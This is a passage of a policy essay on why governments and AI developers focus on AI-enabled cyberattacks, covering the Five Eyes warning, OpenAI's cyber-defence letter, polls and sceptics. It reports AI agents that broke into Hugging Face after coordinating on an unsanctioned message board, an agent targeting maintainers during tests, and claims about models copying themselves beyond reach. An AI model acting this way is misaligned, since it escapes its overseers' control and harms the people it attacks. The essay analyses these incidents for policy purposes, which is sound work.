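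Press attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks is harder to judge. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic and environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use and 20% covered safety failures of AI systems. Malicious use was the most common category in Britain, Australia, India and Israel. But that category combines cyberattacks with disinformation, and many of the examples from American outlets concerned political bias. The study is therefore weak evidence about coverage of cyberattacks, and its data end before the events of 2026.

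The evidence of a special focus on cyberattacks is strongest for the US government and the AI developers. President Trump's June order based its classified tests of frontier models on cyber ability alone. OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyber defence, mostly in model access, while its Foundation was preparing $130 million in grants for four kinds of AI danger combined.

### Two warnings

In a joint warning on 22 June 2026, the leaders of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

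The agencies asked company boards and executives to do five things: take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, control who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that these actions "are not new". They offered no money and asked nothing specific of AI developers.

Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the Five Eyes agencies' warning unprecedented. The headline slightly changes the meaning, because the agencies said adversaries were already using AI and were forecasting what models would be able to do. That forecast has held up well, as GPT-6 Astra later solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol.

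The agencies also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. The timing was awkward because the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its strongest models ten days earlier and did not allow them back until July.

The second warning came from industry on 27 August, when OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed. The letter said defenders had "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months".

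| Asked of | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat defence as urgently as a live incident, fix the worst weaknesses and check that the fixes work |
| Security and technology companies | Make AI defences usable by infrastructure operators and help install them |
| Governments | Fund essential services that lack staff or money, widen trusted access and impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical help, and make AI agents traceable |

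The letter does not oblige its signatories to do any of this and sets no deadlines or sums of money, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reports that OpenAI itself committed to subsidise access to its cyber models, let companies test their defences with its models through authorised partners, and keep publishing security tools and findings.

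CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* noted that "the coming months" was the signatories' own estimate, not an independent finding. CrowdStrike's count of intrusions ends in June, so it cannot be used to test that estimate. The PHP emergency in October ended without any known mass attack, which is mildly reassuring, but the flaws involved were unusually hard to exploit.

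The letter appeared one day after OpenAI's full report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, discussed the letter in the context of such escapes. Yet the signatories wrote almost entirely about attackers and defenders. They addressed the problem of agents attacking on their own mainly by asking that agents be monitored and made traceable.

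### Why governments and developers concentrate on cyber

Cyberattacks draw attention because they have visible victims. When an attack forces a town to boil its water, reporters can interview the residents and officials have to answer for it. But a danger can get government funding without visible harm. Britain gave more to biosecurity than to cyber defence, even though nobody appears to have documented an epidemic that someone started with AI's help.

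National-security professionals also worry about harms that have not happened yet. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of those surveyed, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons or would within three years, and 52% called AI's ability to find security flaws and turn them into cyberattacks a critical risk. A third expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme AI risks, supported the survey, and people who already worried about such risks may have been more willing to answer its 70 questions.

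Loss of control now has visible incidents too, but they look like cyberattacks. Agents acting without human direction broke into Hugging Face, and one targeted open-source maintainers during AISI's tests. Some of what looks like attention to cyberattacks is therefore attention to loss of control. Security teams handle these incidents because they know how to investigate a break-in.

Cyber ability is also much easier to measure. AISI can let a model attack a simulated company and count the steps it completes without harming anyone. A tester can ask a model to design a pathogen but cannot release the result to see whether it spreads. The think tank's respondents disagreed about how much such designs matter, because some thought producing and spreading a pathogen was still the hard part. Loss of control is even harder to test, because testers need to find out what a model would do when it had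 a real opportunity and nobody was watching.

This partly explains why US officials built their June framework around cyber tests. But governments also get good measurements of whatever they pay people to measure, and AISI has cyber ranges because somebody thought cyber was important enough to build them.

Existing institutions probably best explain what governments have done. CISA could give federal agencies three days to fix a flaw because it already had the legal power, the staff and a list of flaws that attackers were using. All six signatories of the Five Eyes statement already worked on cybersecurity full time. Biosecurity can draw on health ministries, laboratories and disease surveillance, so it should also do fairly well, and in Britain it has. Only a few young bodies, such as AISI, deal with loss of control, and Britain has had to fund a new unit for agents that operate outside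 their controls.

AI companies have another reason to focus on cyberattacks: they can sell the defence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI used the same December 2025 blog post to warn of the risk and to announce work on defensive tools and plans for special access for defenders. Many signatories of the August letter, including CrowdStrike, Check Point and Cloudflare, also sell cybersecurity.

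But companies can also supply their models for biological defence. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits. Commercial interest should therefore lead companies to support any kind of defence that uses a lot of AI, and to give much less support to remedies that mean selling less of it, such as delaying a model. The August letter is consistent with this. The Five Eyes agencies, which have no product to sell but do compete for budgets, gave a similar warning two months earlier.

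Cyber defence may also be easier for Democrats and Republicans to agree on than AI risk in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But Senators Cantwell and Rounds, who are from opposite parties, wrote together about cyber defence.

Agreement between the parties does not clearly explain why cyberattacks draw more attention than other AI dangers, because Democrats and Republicans also agree about the risk of losing control of AI. In *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. The wording encouraged people to agree, so the true level of concern may be lower, but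 it did so equally for both parties. In the same poll, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans favoured government tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

### The sceptics

Some security specialists think the alarm has gone too far. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who said people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He takes the break-ins by AI agents seriously, but rejects the inference that an AI that can hack will also control everything and kill everyone.

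An Anthropic employee who had resigned over safety said that nobody could unplug a frontier model after its release, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, replied that the strongest models need specialised machines that are in effect supercomputers. These exist almost only in data centres, he said, so there was "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models running in the wild.

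Tait's argument gives good reason to doubt that a model could hide on home computers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent can do a lot of damage while its model stays in the data centre. People can also run open-weight models on rented machines, and in July the best of these were only months behind the leading models.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Martin said this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape law enforcement. That standard is fair, because outsiders can do little to assess a warning that gives only a date and a catastrophic outcome. AISI publishes the steps a model completed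 and the conditions of the test, so outsiders can argue about whether the result matters.

Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. The Five Eyes agencies largely agree with the sceptics about the remedies, since all five actions they recommend are standard practice. But many organisations do not take them, as the July attacks on water systems showed.

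It is also sensible to give less weight to warnings from people who sell the defence. The public already seems to do so, since 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But some of the sceptics also have commercial interests. Guerrero-Saade works for a security company, and Hartman is now an executive at the technology firm Merlin Group. Tests by AISI and repairs by Mozilla are better evidence than anyone's forecast, and they support the claim that models have become very good at finding flaws, but not the claim that disaster is months away.

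### What the attention may crowd out

No government appears to have openly moved money from another AI danger to cyber. Britain funded cyber defence, biosecurity and model testing in one package, so alarm about one danger may help fund work on the others. Some of the work also overlaps, because live monitoring and strict limits on what an agent can access are useful both when a criminal uses the agent and when the agent ignores its instructions.

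Narrow rules, such as the cyber-only tests in the June order, are more worrying than budgets. Once officials have designed tests, set thresholds and hired staff for cyber, adding biology will take new tests and different experts. Meanwhile, a developer may come to treat the government's cyber test as the only one that matters.

Concentrating on cyberattacks could also worsen two of the dangers that experts ranked among the most severe: racing between AI developers and the concentration of power. Developers have a reason to build better models faster if defenders must have them before attackers do. Withholding the strongest models from general release because they are too dangerous leaves a few companies and officials to decide who gets them. Both policies may be justified, but almost none of the large companies they would affect mention either danger in public.

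Neither the Five Eyes agencies nor the signatories of the August letter asked developers to slow down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Most voters also want new regulations and think the Trump administration and Congress take AI risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Better cyber defence would do little about political manipulation and lost jobs, the harms Americans rank highest.
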